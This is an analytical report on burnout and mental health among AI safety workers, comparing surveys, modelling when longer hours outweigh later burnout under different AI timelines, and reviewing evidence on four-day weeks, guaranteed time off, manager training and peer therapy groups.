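In August 2026 Julian Hazell posted about these results on the EA Forum and LessWrong. He shared the anxiety and wanted others to suggest solutions. He acknowledged the self-selection but still thought the rates were high. He assumed that AI safety staff were much like the rest of the sample, or possibly worse off, but said he had not checked this.

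Hazell asked the AI model Fable 5 how much the field loses to mental health problems. It estimated 6 to 7% of the workforce's total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3 and 13%. Hazell had only skimmed its report, but found the conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

If the field has 1,100 full-time staff, a 6.5% loss of output is equivalent to losing about 70 of them. The loss would be 6.5% if the 52% who reported at least moderate harm each lost an eighth of their output, or five hours of a 40-hour week, and nobody else lost any. That seems plausible, but nobody asked the respondents how many hours they lost.

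In 2018 Danica Willbanks surveyed 303 effective altruists about their previous two weeks. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* reports that they worked 16,737 hours and missed 1,758 because of mental illness, which is 9.5% of the combined total. This figure does not count time when people worked more slowly because of mental illness. But 45% of the respondents had a diagnosed mental disorder, far more than one would expect in the general population, so either the movement or the survey attracts people with these conditions. Respondents also averaged only about 28 hours of work a week, so many probably did not have full-time jobs. The survey shows that Fable 5's estimate is not absurdly high, but it can't confirm the estimate.

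A commenter on Hazell's post objected that people feel stressed because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are working on the problem. The same belief also motivates them to change careers and work hard, so the 6 to 7% figure includes the loss from that belief but not the extra work. An organisation could probably recover some of the loss by helping its staff to sleep and take holidays, but it might lose output if it made them care less.

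### Other surveys of the movement

Two later surveys of effective altruists provide even less evidence about how common these problems are. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* analyses 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. However, the survey's aim was to learn about people who were already struggling, rather than to estimate how many there were.

In *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, Emily Jennings reported that participants estimated they worked nearly 15 hours a week less than they had planned. About two-thirds attributed two of every three lost hours to their mental well-being or other internal reasons. Their average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 across the European Union in 2018. Jennings warned that the survey could not show how common any problem was in the effective altruism movement, because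 it had been heavily advertised among people interested in mental health. The shortfall in hours may also partly reflect ambitious plans, since most participants had aimed for between 31 and 60 productive hours a week.

A movement organiser in Australia and New Zealand surveyed 37 people, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Two-thirds said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career. The organiser did not ask about burnout, and the loneliness figure includes the 20 people who did not yet work in the field.

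### Academics and technology workers

The 59% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how other ambitious young professionals are doing. In the comments on Hazell's post, Kelly Bene compared Greenberg's results with studies of early-career academics, found with help from an AI model. The figures look similar, but the studies asked different questions.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics | How the questions differ |
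|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% of 6,320 PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns | The students ranked their concerns, and someone can rank a mild concern highly |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students | The academic figure counts only frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% of PhD students in a meta-analysis | The academic figure counts clinically significant symptoms, while Greenberg's includes ordinary worry |
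| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students in the same meta-analysis | The academic figure again requires clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin | The academic figure covers only severe loneliness, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers | Greenberg also counted people who had considered cutting back |

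In five of the six rows, the academic studies used stricter criteria, so Greenberg's respondents would probably have scored lower on the academics' questions. The clinical results allow a fairer comparison. Very few of his respondents appeared to have an anxiety or depressive disorder, whereas about a sixth of PhD students had significant symptoms of anxiety and a quarter had significant symptoms of depression. On that evidence, people in high-impact causes may be doing better than PhD students. But reporting symptoms on a questionnaire is not the same as having a disorder, and the table's two surveys of *Nature* readers, one of PhD students and one of postdoctoral researchers, also relied on volunteers.

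Technology workers give a more direct comparison for burnout. Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed 5,332 people for *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, and 55.7% described themselves as at least moderately burned out, up from 44.7% a year earlier. About a quarter were very or completely burned out. The 55.7% excludes people who felt only slightly burned out, though they could well have chosen burnout from Greenberg's list. The respondents were also volunteers, who came through a newsletter about building products and careers.

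Another survey of the technology industry that year, by the jobs site Dice, put burnout at 46%, according to *Increased AI expectations without guidance leads to employee burnout* (2026). The two results for roughly the same industry are ten points apart, three times the gap between Greenberg's figure and Segal and Rachitsky's. Comparing AI safety with the whole industry may also make AI safety look better than it should, because many AI safety organisations are small and burnout in technology rises with company size. In firms of up to ten people, Segal and Rachitsky found that 42% were at least moderately burned out.

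Burnout may be rising in other non-profits too. Fortune (2026) reported that mentions of burnout in reviews on Glassdoor, where employees rate their companies, rose by 65% in a year, and that non-profits, healthcare and technology were under the most pressure. However, people can complain more about burnout without suffering more from it.

These comparisons make it hard to argue from the 59% alone that AI safety has an exceptional problem, but they cannot show whether it is better or worse than the other fields.

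### Whether the subject itself is to blame

Some people who counsel AI safety staff think working on a possible catastrophe harms them in distinctive ways. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, wrote that he noticed patterns highly specific to these clients, and that fear of doom was only one of them. *Knowing too much alone*, by a coach in the field, describes clients who cannot talk about their work with friends or therapists. They first have to explain how an AI system could escape human control, which may take most of a therapy session, and they expect people to laugh at them.

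The coach compared their distress to "pre-traumatic stress", which is distress about something terrible that has not happened yet. Researchers first studied it in soldiers before deployment, and others later applied the idea to climate scientists. The coach acknowledged reasoning by analogy, knew of no study of AI safety staff, and disclosed a professional interest in the subject. Therapists and coaches also see only people who seek help, and they rarely see enough clients from other fields, such as accounting or biology, to know which troubles are unique to AI safety.

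Kelly Bene suspected a more ordinary explanation. Long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers make people miserable in many professions. People in AI safety may prefer to blame the importance of their work because that is more flattering. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* similarly points out that people in most fields, including teaching, dentistry and restaurant work, can tell a story about why their field is bad for them.

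Greenberg's results give some support to the ordinary explanation. The problems most closely tied to catastrophe were among the least common, with 22% choosing fear of death and 29% hopelessness or depression. The most common problems, trouble switching off and impostor syndrome, would be familiar to a junior lawyer. But a safety researcher may have them for different reasons. If the researcher can't stop working because people might die, the risk of catastrophe is still the cause, even though the survey records only trouble switching off. The programme manager who talked to the Generator participant about burnout also blamed the moral stakes.

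The 2018 survey also provides weak evidence against the view that the movement's ideas harm people's mental health. If they did, the most involved members should have had the worst mental health. Instead, more involved members had slightly better mental health in 17 of 20 statistical tests, though none of the differences was statistically significant. People harmed by the ideas may also have left the movement before the survey.

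### Demands and resources

Both explanations could be true, and the job demands–resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues proposed in 2001, shows how they might fit together. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload or distressing material. Resources are the parts that help people do the job and make it worthwhile, such as control over their work, useful feedback, a supportive manager and job security. In the model, high demands mainly lead to exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly leads people to disengage. Later versions add that resources soften the effect of demands.

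Preventing a catastrophe is a heavy demand because the work never ends and failure would be terrible. It also gives people a sense of purpose, which is a resource and may be why some of Greenberg's respondents felt better once they had started. An insecure post or a poor manager takes resources away. Two researchers with the same fears about AI could therefore fare very differently if one has a permanent job and a helpful manager while the other has three months of funding and a supervisor who rarely replies.

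The survey of technology workers fits the model in one respect, because the quality of people's managers predicted burnout more strongly than their role, the size of their company or their feelings about AI. Only about a quarter of respondents rated their manager as highly effective. AI safety may have a similar weakness. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports that several residents in the Generator programme found that senior colleagues did not make clear what they expected.

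In the same survey, contractors and freelancers were the most worried about losing their work, yet they were among the least burned out. They may have had more control over their time, or avoided the tedious parts of a permanent job. AI safety fellows have similarly insecure work but not necessarily the same freedom, because they depend on a mentor's opinion of them for their next post. Still, the result suggests that insecurity may make people anxious about the future without exhausting them.

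The model helps make sense of these findings, but it isn't good for choosing between the explanations. Almost anything about a job can count as a demand or a resource, so the model can fit nearly any result.

### How insecure the careers are

One reader replied to Kelly Bene that academia is a special case because it has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security. The reader argued that AI safety is relatively well funded, so if its staff are just as distressed, something else must be harming them. Kelly Bene answered that many people in AI safety also move between short-term positions, often shorter than those in academia. A postdoctoral researcher usually has a contract for a year or more, while many fellowships last nine weeks to five months.

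The evidence on careers only partly supports this answer. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine of the more advanced fellowships. Of these, 21.5% had done more than one of the nine, and 11.1% had gone on to another afterwards. The share who went on to another was 20.2% at ERA and 6.9% at MATS. Clay thought the overall figure suggested some inefficiency. Almost nine in ten had not gone on to another, but some were still in their first fellowship, and others may have moved to a short grant or temporary post that he did not count.

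According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 50 fellows applied to continue their research after the main programme and 36 were accepted. They generally had to find outside funding first, so even successful fellows faced another round of applications within months. Five months after the extension, MATS had responses from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

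People may choose independent research, and it gives them control over their work, which is a resource in the model. But it can also mean applying for another grant every six months. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey of the programme's former fellows, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 39% said job recommendations would help them. In Australia and New Zealand, people in the field named the lack of well-paid local jobs as their greatest obstacle, followed by a lack of mentors.

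So many people starting AI safety careers do have insecure work. However, none of these studies included questions about burnout, and job insecurity cannot easily explain why someone with a permanent post at an established organisation burns out. Kelly Bene found no census of the field that distinguished permanent staff from fellows, grant-holders and people looking for work, so it is unclear whether permanent staff or the others are more typical.

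### Data that would separate the explanations

A useful study would give the same standard burnout questionnaire to four groups: permanent AI safety staff, AI safety fellows, permanent machine-learning engineers in other fields, and machine-learning researchers on short contracts. If burnout were more common among the fellows and short-contract researchers than in the two permanent groups, short contracts would be the likelier cause. If it were more common in both AI safety groups than in the other two, the subject of the work would look more important. The study would also need to record hours and management quality, because AI safety staff might work longer or have less experienced managers.

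Employers would have to send the questionnaire to everyone and give them working time to answer it. If 90% of the staff replied, the results would be far better evidence about the field than another survey of volunteers, even if the survey covered only 100 people. An outside body should collect the answers, since few people would admit to burnout on a form their manager might read.

This study could still mislead if anxious people are more likely to take up AI safety. Comparing colleagues at the same organisation would help a little. Those who expect a catastrophe within three years have the same managers and contracts as those who expect none for thirty, so a large difference in burnout between them would be hard to blame on the employer. But exhaustion may also make people gloomier about the future.

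Fellowships are in the best position to find out what comes first. They could ask all applicants about burnout and their beliefs about AI, then ask everyone again a year later, including the people they rejected. Rejected applicants near the cut-off have much the same fears and ambitions as those who narrowly got in, but many will have gone back to ordinary jobs. If both groups are equally burned out a year later, something other than working in AI safety is probably responsible.

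## When extra work now is worth a burnout later

An employer who knew exactly how often long weeks lead to burnout would still have to decide how much burnout to accept. Buck Shlegeris and Anna Salamon disagreed about this partly because they made different assumptions about how fast a person's future work loses value. A simple model illustrates how much such assumptions matter, but its inputs are guesses because nobody has measured them for AI safety staff.

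### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher produces r units of work a year, where one unit is a normal year's output at 40 hours a week. The researcher burns out at a yearly rate b and then leaves the field for good. Meanwhile, work loses value at a yearly rate d, because more people may be available to do it later or because AI may have transformed the world by then. The expected value of all the researcher's future work is:

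total value = r ÷ (d + b)

The rates b and d are added together because the field misses out whether the work comes too late to matter or never happens. Dividing 1 by a rate gives an average time. If b is 0.05 per year, people last 20 years on average before they burn out. If d is 0.1 per year, work keeps its value for 10 years on average, and this average is the researcher's horizon.

At 40 hours a week, let r be 1 and b be 0.05. At 60 hours, let r be 1.3 and b be 0.25, so people last only four years on average.

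| Rate at which work loses value (d) | Horizon | Total value at 40 hours | Total value at 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 6.67 | 3.71 |
| 0.62 | about 1.6 years | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.95 | 1.04 |

If the work will matter for ten years, the researcher who works 60 hours a week achieves little more than half as much as the one who works 40. If it will matter for less than about 1.6 years, the one who works 60 hours achieves slightly more. With a one-year horizon, the longer hours add about a month of normal work, but they also raise the chance of burning out within that year from about 5% to 20%.

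The result depends heavily on the guess that 60-hour weeks add 30% to output. If they add only 10%, they produce more output overall only when the horizon is shorter than about six months. The result depends just as heavily on the burnout rates. With a ten-year horizon, 60-hour weeks would produce more only if they less than doubled the risk of burnout, but the model uses a fivefold increase.

### When people come back

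If everyone who burns out returns fully recovered after six months, and work never loses its value, long hours produce more even without short timelines. The 60-hour researcher works for four years on average, takes six months off and starts again, which comes to 1.16 units a year, compared with 0.98 for the 40-hour researcher. Long hours would still produce more as long as they raised output above about 1.10 units per year of work.

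If absences last longer than about 1.6 years on average, 40 hours is better again. This matches the horizon at which the schedules tied, because in both cases going from 40 hours to 60 adds 0.3 to yearly output and 0.2 to the yearly rate of burnout, so it is worthwhile only if each burnout destroys less than 1.5 units of work. A burnout can destroy that little because the person soon returns, or because little of their later work would have mattered anyway. Whether people come back is therefore as important as timelines.

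Most real burnouts lead to something between a six-month break and a permanent exit. The next table keeps the ten-year horizon and changes only what happens after the burnout.

| What happens after a burnout | Total value at 40 hours | Total value at 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves for good | 6.67 | 3.71 |
| One in five leaves for good and the rest return after six months | 8.93 | 8.14 |
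| Everyone returns after six months but produces only 0.8 units a year from then on | 9.20 | 9.15 |
| Everyone returns after six months, fully recovered | 9.76 | 11.59 |

If more than about 12% of the people who burn out never return, 40-hour weeks produce more work in total over this horizon. It is hard to know whether the share in AI safety is above or below that.

### How long recovery takes

The longest follow-ups come from Sweden, where doctors diagnose a severe form of burnout as exhaustion disorder. *Long-term follow-up of residual symptoms in patients treated for stress-related exhaustion* (Glise, Wiegner and Jonsdottir, 2020) surveyed 217 former patients of a Gothenburg clinic seven years after they sought help. By then, 87% were not on sick leave, but only 16% said they had fully recovered, and 73% said they coped less well with stress. Doctors examined 163 of the clinic's former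 patients and judged that 31% still had stress-related exhaustion.

Many of those who went back to work changed jobs. *Self-reported changes in work situation* (Beno, Hensing and colleagues, 2021) found that 47% of the Gothenburg patients had changed workplace because of their illness and 23% had cut their hours. *Symptoms, work situation and work functioning 10 years after rehabilitation* (Eskilsson, Olsson and colleagues, 2024) followed 107 patients of another clinic for about ten years. Of those in work or study, 73% had changed workplace. Average symptoms had stopped improving a year after rehabilitation ended.

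A move like this can count as a recovery in the health statistics and still be a permanent loss to AI safety. A burned-out researcher who becomes a maths teacher is as lost to the field as one who never works again, whereas if they join another safety organisation, only their first employer loses them. The studies don't show how many patients changed profession, but in a small field where most employers know each other, the share could easily be above 12%.

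Six months is a reasonable guess for many people who return to work, but optimistic for severe cases. *Diagnosis-specific Cumulative Incidence of Return-to-work*, a study of 1,209 employees on long sick leave from Japanese companies, found that 82% of those with mental disorders went back to work within three and a half years. Across all illnesses, about nine in ten returns came within a year. *Long-term stability of return to work after a workplace-oriented intervention* (Karlson, Jönsson and Österberg, 2014) tracked two groups of Swedish employees on leave for burnout. After two and a half years, 82% of one group and 78% of the other were working at least a quarter of their normal hours.

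Symptoms often last longer than sick leave. In *Course of mental symptoms in patients with stress-related exhaustion*, patients improved most in the first three months of treatment, but a third still had severe symptoms after 18 months. *A narrative review of the physiology and health effects of burnout* reports that only about 12 to 27% of medical students and junior doctors recover fully from severe burnout within a year, even if they make suitable efforts to recover.

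Most of these people were ill enough to need specialist treatment or months of leave. Milder burnout leads to far less missed work. *Physical, psychological and occupational consequences of job burnout*, a review of long-term studies, describes one in which the quarter of workers with the highest burnout scores missed 13.6 days a year, compared with 5.4 for the quarter with the lowest. Eight extra days are about 3 or 4% of a working year. If most of the people who tick "burnout" in surveys of effective altruists are like these workers, the 59% rate is a poor guide to how many will leave, and b could be much lower than an estimate based on it.

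Swedish patients also had long treatment programmes and a social insurance system that could pay them while they recovered. A fellow with three months of funding may have neither. Some fellows would go back to work sooner because they need the money, and others would take a less demanding job outside the field.

### How fast work is losing value in 2026

Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The same forecasters put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

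If human work stopped mattering on the day such AI arrived, 35% would correspond to a d of about 0.4 and 65% to about 0.9. The schedules tie at a d of 0.62, roughly midway between those values. So even people with some of the shortest published timelines can't be sure that long hours are worth a permanent burnout.

The forecast changed mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026)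 calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A larger panel expects a much longer wait. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. That implies a d of at most 0.03. In the model, 40 hours a week is then worth 12.5 units and 60 hours only 4.6.

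There are good reasons to doubt the 2050 date. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. Its experts also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts had underestimated progress over 18 months, and that superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had underestimated it even more. But underestimating the last 18 months of progress does not show that a forecast for the next 24 years is wrong by two decades.

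Forecasts of short timelines also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's timelines became only slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), then jumped in November. Someone who starts working 60 hours a week because of one update can go back to 40 after the next, provided they haven't burned out.

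The growth of the field also reduces the value of later work. If each person's contribution shrank in proportion as the workforce grew, the rise from 400 people to 1,100 in three years would mean a d of about 0.34. Some of that rise may reflect a more thorough count, since the curve fitted to technical staff grows by only 21% a year, which gives a d of 0.19. Neither rate reaches 0.62 alone, but either can be added to the rate from timelines. Someone who accepts 0.34 for growth needs only another 0.28 from timelines, which corresponds to a 25% chance each year that AI makes their work irrelevant.

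Growth may have sped up since that count. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn data showing that AI safety vacancies rose 91% in a year, though these include jobs in areas such as child-safety policy. AI agents could add far more labour than recruitment does. If a thousand agents can run an experiment next year that takes one engineer a month today, the engineer has good reason to do only the experiments that can't wait.

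### Several timelines at once

Few people are certain when AI will transform the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence can't pin down the date, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

Suppose someone thinks a one-year horizon and a ten-year horizon are equally likely, and burnout is permanent. In the model, working 40 hours a week is then worth 3.81 units on average, and working 60 hours is worth 2.38. Long hours gain very little if the horizon is short and lose a lot if it is long, so the person would need to be about 97% sure of the one-year horizon before committing to 60 hours. They could reduce their hours later if AI progress slowed, which would somewhat lower the confidence they need.

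The calculation assumes that an hour of work today is worth the same on either timeline. Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a reason to doubt this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argues that people should prefer earlier work, other things being equal, and may be neglecting the possibility that AI comes soon, because nobody will have time to deal with it later. If today's work were worth ten times as much on the short timeline, the person would need to be only about 77% sure of that timeline.

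Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the opposing case. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI, without binding international agreements on it. Safety staff might then have few ways to influence what happens, however hard they worked. A longer timeline would give a new law or research field more time to make a difference.

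### Work now or good decisions later

Faster AI progress makes some work more urgent. A team testing a model before its developer lets it run research has to finish by then, and a policy proposal is most useful while governments are still deciding what to do. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, and anyone trying to make that happen in 2027 can't put the work off until 2030.

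A few later decisions may matter more than months of ordinary work. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave reasons to do some work early and some late. Choosing a direction, building skills and expanding the field are best done early, because later work builds on them. Projects that need many steps in sequence are also best done early. But people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, and can aim their work better once they see the danger more clearly.

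Suppose a researcher expects to advise a company in 18 months on whether to trust an AI system with its research. By then, someone who works 60 hours a week will have produced about 0.18 units more on average than someone who works 40. But the person working 60 hours will have a 69% chance of still being there without having burned out, compared with 93% for the person working 40. If good advice then is worth more than about nine months of ordinary work, 40 hours is the better choice, even though the basic model favours 60 for a horizon this short.

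Some early work can make those later decisions easier. *How do we prepare for final crunch time* suggests compiling an official list of AI safety problems, so that people can use it to check any argument that a system is safe. A tired adviser could then rely a little less on memory.

The case for long hours in 2026 is therefore strongest for people who do urgent, well-defined work that AI will soon be able to do, and who don't expect to make important decisions later. Colleagues who agree on AI timelines could still reasonably work different hours.

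### Replacements, colleagues and the person's own good

The model covers one person, but an employer can hire someone else. If the employer always finds an equally good replacement within six months, its average output is the same as if the original person had come back: 1.16 units a year at 60 hours and 0.98 at 40. Long hours then benefit the employer even if everyone who burns out leaves the field for good, because the employer does not bear all the harm, as Redwood's critics pointed out.

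Some people are much harder to replace than others. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider interview, METR's founder Beth Barnes said that a lack of talent, not money, was holding back the organisation's growth. METR had 35 staff, offered salaries of up to $503,000 and wanted to be many times larger. Replacing a senior evaluator there could take a long time. A fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants can fill an empty place almost immediately, so it has the least financial reason to protect its fellows from burnout, even though they have the longest careers ahead of them.

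Growing skill partly offsets discounting. If a researcher's output rises by about 20% a year, that cancels roughly 0.2 of d, so a rate of 0.7 would become 0.5 and 40 hours would again be the better choice. Long hours might speed up learning, as Arjun Panickssery argued, but that only helps people who stay long enough to use what they learn.

One person's hours can also affect colleagues. Suppose a research lead works 60 hours a week, five colleagues feel they should keep up, and each colleague's yearly risk of burnout rises from 5% to 10%. That adds an expected 0.25 burnouts a year among the colleagues, more than the 0.2 the lead adds by working longer. The model leaves out this effect, as well as serious mistakes such as a tired tester passing a dangerous AI system.

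The model also leaves out the effects on the researcher's own life. With a one-year horizon, seven people who switched from 40 hours a week to 60 would together gain about seven months of work, and roughly one more of them would burn out than if they had stayed at 40. If that person's burnout were as severe as the Swedish patients', they might still have trouble coping with stress seven years later. People can accept that risk for themselves, but a manager who requires the longer hours makes the decision for them.

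## What employers have tried and whether it worked

Managers who ask for long hours can try to reduce the harm by shortening the week, guaranteeing some time off, running the team better or helping individuals cope. Researchers have tested all four approaches in other workplaces, but the only programme with published evaluations among people close to AI safety seems to be a set of peer-led therapy groups.

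### Shorter weeks at full pay

The largest study of a four-day week appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries as they worked shorter weeks for six months without losing pay. The organisations first spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. The Jerusalem Post reports that average burnout then fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 out of 10.

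The researchers compared these employees with 285 others at 12 companies that kept their usual hours, according to Scimex. Companies were not assigned at random but volunteered for the trial, so their managers probably liked the idea already. The comparison companies were all American and included many non-profits and social services, according to New Atlas. Employees also rated their own wellbeing, and may have exaggerated the benefits in the hope of keeping their day off. The study did not measure companies' output, but more than 90% of the participating companies kept the arrangement, which suggests that few noticed a serious loss of output.

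Working hours fell by only about five a week on average, according to HealthDay's *Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says*, so the results offer little evidence about what would happen if a team went from 60 hours to 50. Preparation for the shorter week, such as cancelling useless meetings, may also explain some of the benefit. The psychologist Dougal Sutherland, quoted in Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*, doubted that shorter hours would work as well without it. An AI safety organisation could make the same preparations without shortening its work week.

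*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller but better-designed Swedish trial, in which researchers randomly assigned whole workplaces to keep their normal hours or cut them by a quarter. For 18 months, 354 people worked about 29 hours a week instead of 39, while 226 others kept their normal hours. Those with shorter weeks slept better and felt less stressed.

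The Swedish workplaces received money to hire extra staff. Few AI safety teams could easily use such money, because experienced evaluators are hard to find, and a team of six that cut its hours by the same amount would need two more people to do the same work. Utzet and colleagues also describe a Belgian non-profit whose roughly 60 staff went from 36 hours a week to 30. Work interfered less with their family lives, but any improvement in mental exhaustion was small enough to be due to chance.

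### Guaranteed time off

Consultants work hours much closer to those of the most intense AI safety teams. In *Making Time Off Predictable* (2009), Perlow and Porter describe two experiments at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The first required a team of four to take one full day off in the middle of every working week, and BCG added a fifth consultant to make up the time. The second, on another project, gave each consultant one night off a week, fixed in advance, with no work or email after 6 p.m., and BCG added no extra staff.

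The consultants resisted at first. One project manager expected to make up for the free night by working more at weekends, and others feared that promotions would go to colleagues who visibly worked longer. In the end they took 98% of their scheduled nights off in the planned week. According to Knowledge at Wharton's review of Leslie Perlow's later book, the team's average week fell from 64.5 hours to 57.7, a larger drop than one free evening would usually produce.

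The rest of the saving probably came from a weekly meeting about how the team worked. Consultants checked whether everyone had taken their night off, said whether they could keep up the pace until the end of the project, and discussed worries submitted anonymously. One project leader often handed out new tasks late in the afternoon. After the consultants raised this, the leader began to spread tasks through the day, and the team had fewer late nights.

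Ten more teams then tried the night off. Teams that took only the night off or only the meeting seriously did much worse than those that took both seriously. After five months, consultants on the time-off teams rated six aspects of their work, including job satisfaction and value to clients, 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than consultants on ordinary teams did. Perlow and Porter had chosen the first projects, and keen managers may explain some of the later difference in ratings.

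Even with these weaknesses, the BCG experiments may be more useful to AI safety organisations than the four-day-week study. The participants worked about 60 hours a week for demanding clients, and the night off required no extra staff. A team preparing for a conference or a model release could easily try it.

### Changing how managers run the work

Aust, Møller and colleagues (2023), in *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, examined 52 reviews covering 957 studies. They rated the evidence that organisational changes reduce burnout as strong because good reviews mostly agreed, but the reductions were small. They also found strong evidence for changes to working time, especially those that gave staff more say over their schedules. The reviews disagreed about whether organisational changes work better than programmes for individuals.

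Programmes for individuals are much easier to test than changes to an organisation. A hospital can send a randomly chosen half of its nurses on a meditation course, but it can't easily give a random half of a ward a lighter workload. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* (Jacob, Malaiyappan and colleagues, 2026) found 39 studies of individual programmes and only seven of organisational changes. The individual programmes generally helped, and the organisational results were mixed. However, the reviewers considered only 7 of the 40 randomised trials to be at low risk of bias, so the evidence for individual programmes is fairly weak even though there is more of it.

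One of the better trials of an organisational change involved 867 technology workers. In *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees’ Well-Being?*, Moen, Kelly and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned groups of employees to STAR, a programme that gave staff more control over their working time and encouraged supervisors to support their personal lives. The company announced a merger during the study. STAR reduced burnout and stress over 12 months among employees who had joined the study before the announcement, but it did little for those who joined afterwards. A later review, *The Effect of Employee-Oriented Flexible Work on Mental Health*, notes that burnout also fell in the sample as a whole.

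The merger may have made people too worried about their jobs for flexible hours to help much. If so, an AI safety fellow whose funding ends in three months might gain more from an early decision about the next grant than from a flexible schedule.

Of the six reviews of leadership training that Aust and colleagues examined, some found benefits for staff and others did not. In the most encouraging single trial of manager training, *Workplace mental health training for managers and its effect on sick leave* (2017), Milligan-Saville, Tan and colleagues randomly assigned managers in an Australian fire service to receive four hours of training or none. Over the next six months, work-related sick leave fell by up to 18% among the trained managers' staff, according to HCPLive's *Mental Health Training for Managers Reduces Work-Related Sick Days*.

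Work-related sick leave rose from 0.95% to 1.23% in the comparison group. Canadian HR Reporter's *Australian study shows 4-hour session could mean fewer sick days taken* puts the cost at about A$1,017 per manager and the saving at ten times that. But ordinary sick leave, several times more common, rose in both groups. The trial measured absence, so it can't show whether the training prevented burnout among people who kept coming to work. Online training might be cheaper, but *Web-Based Interactive Training for Managers (Managing Minds at Work)* (Hassard, Blake and colleagues, 2025) was only a pilot to see whether a full trial was feasible.

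### Rethink Wellbeing's therapy groups

Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit, offers mental health programmes to effective altruists. In its main programme, the CBT Lab, small groups meet online with a volunteer facilitator to practise techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In 2026 Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote that, judging by previous groups, participants gain 4 to 8 productive hours a week. If that were true, the programme would be one of the cheapest ways to increase the field's output.

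Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists’ impact* explains how the eight-hour figure was calculated. In 2024, 59 people started the programme, and the results cover the 48 who finished it and filled in the surveys. On average, they worked 2.7 hours a week more than before. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours. Two-thirds of the gain is therefore based on people's ratings of their own productivity. The rest is longer working hours, which are a poor measure of success for people who already have trouble switching off.

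None of the evaluations had a control group. After its first year, Rethink Wellbeing claimed a gain of 5 to 9 hours for 42 participants and planned a randomised trial for 2024. But the trial it registered that year (copy on Syfrah, 2024) let participants choose between versions of the programme and had no group without it.

*Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) analysed three years of results from 218 people. Productivity and mental health improved moderately every year. In 2025, for example, average scores on a depression questionnaire fell from 8.6 to 6.2. The paper, whose authors include Rethink Wellbeing's study director, acknowledges that these results do not prove the programme caused the improvement.

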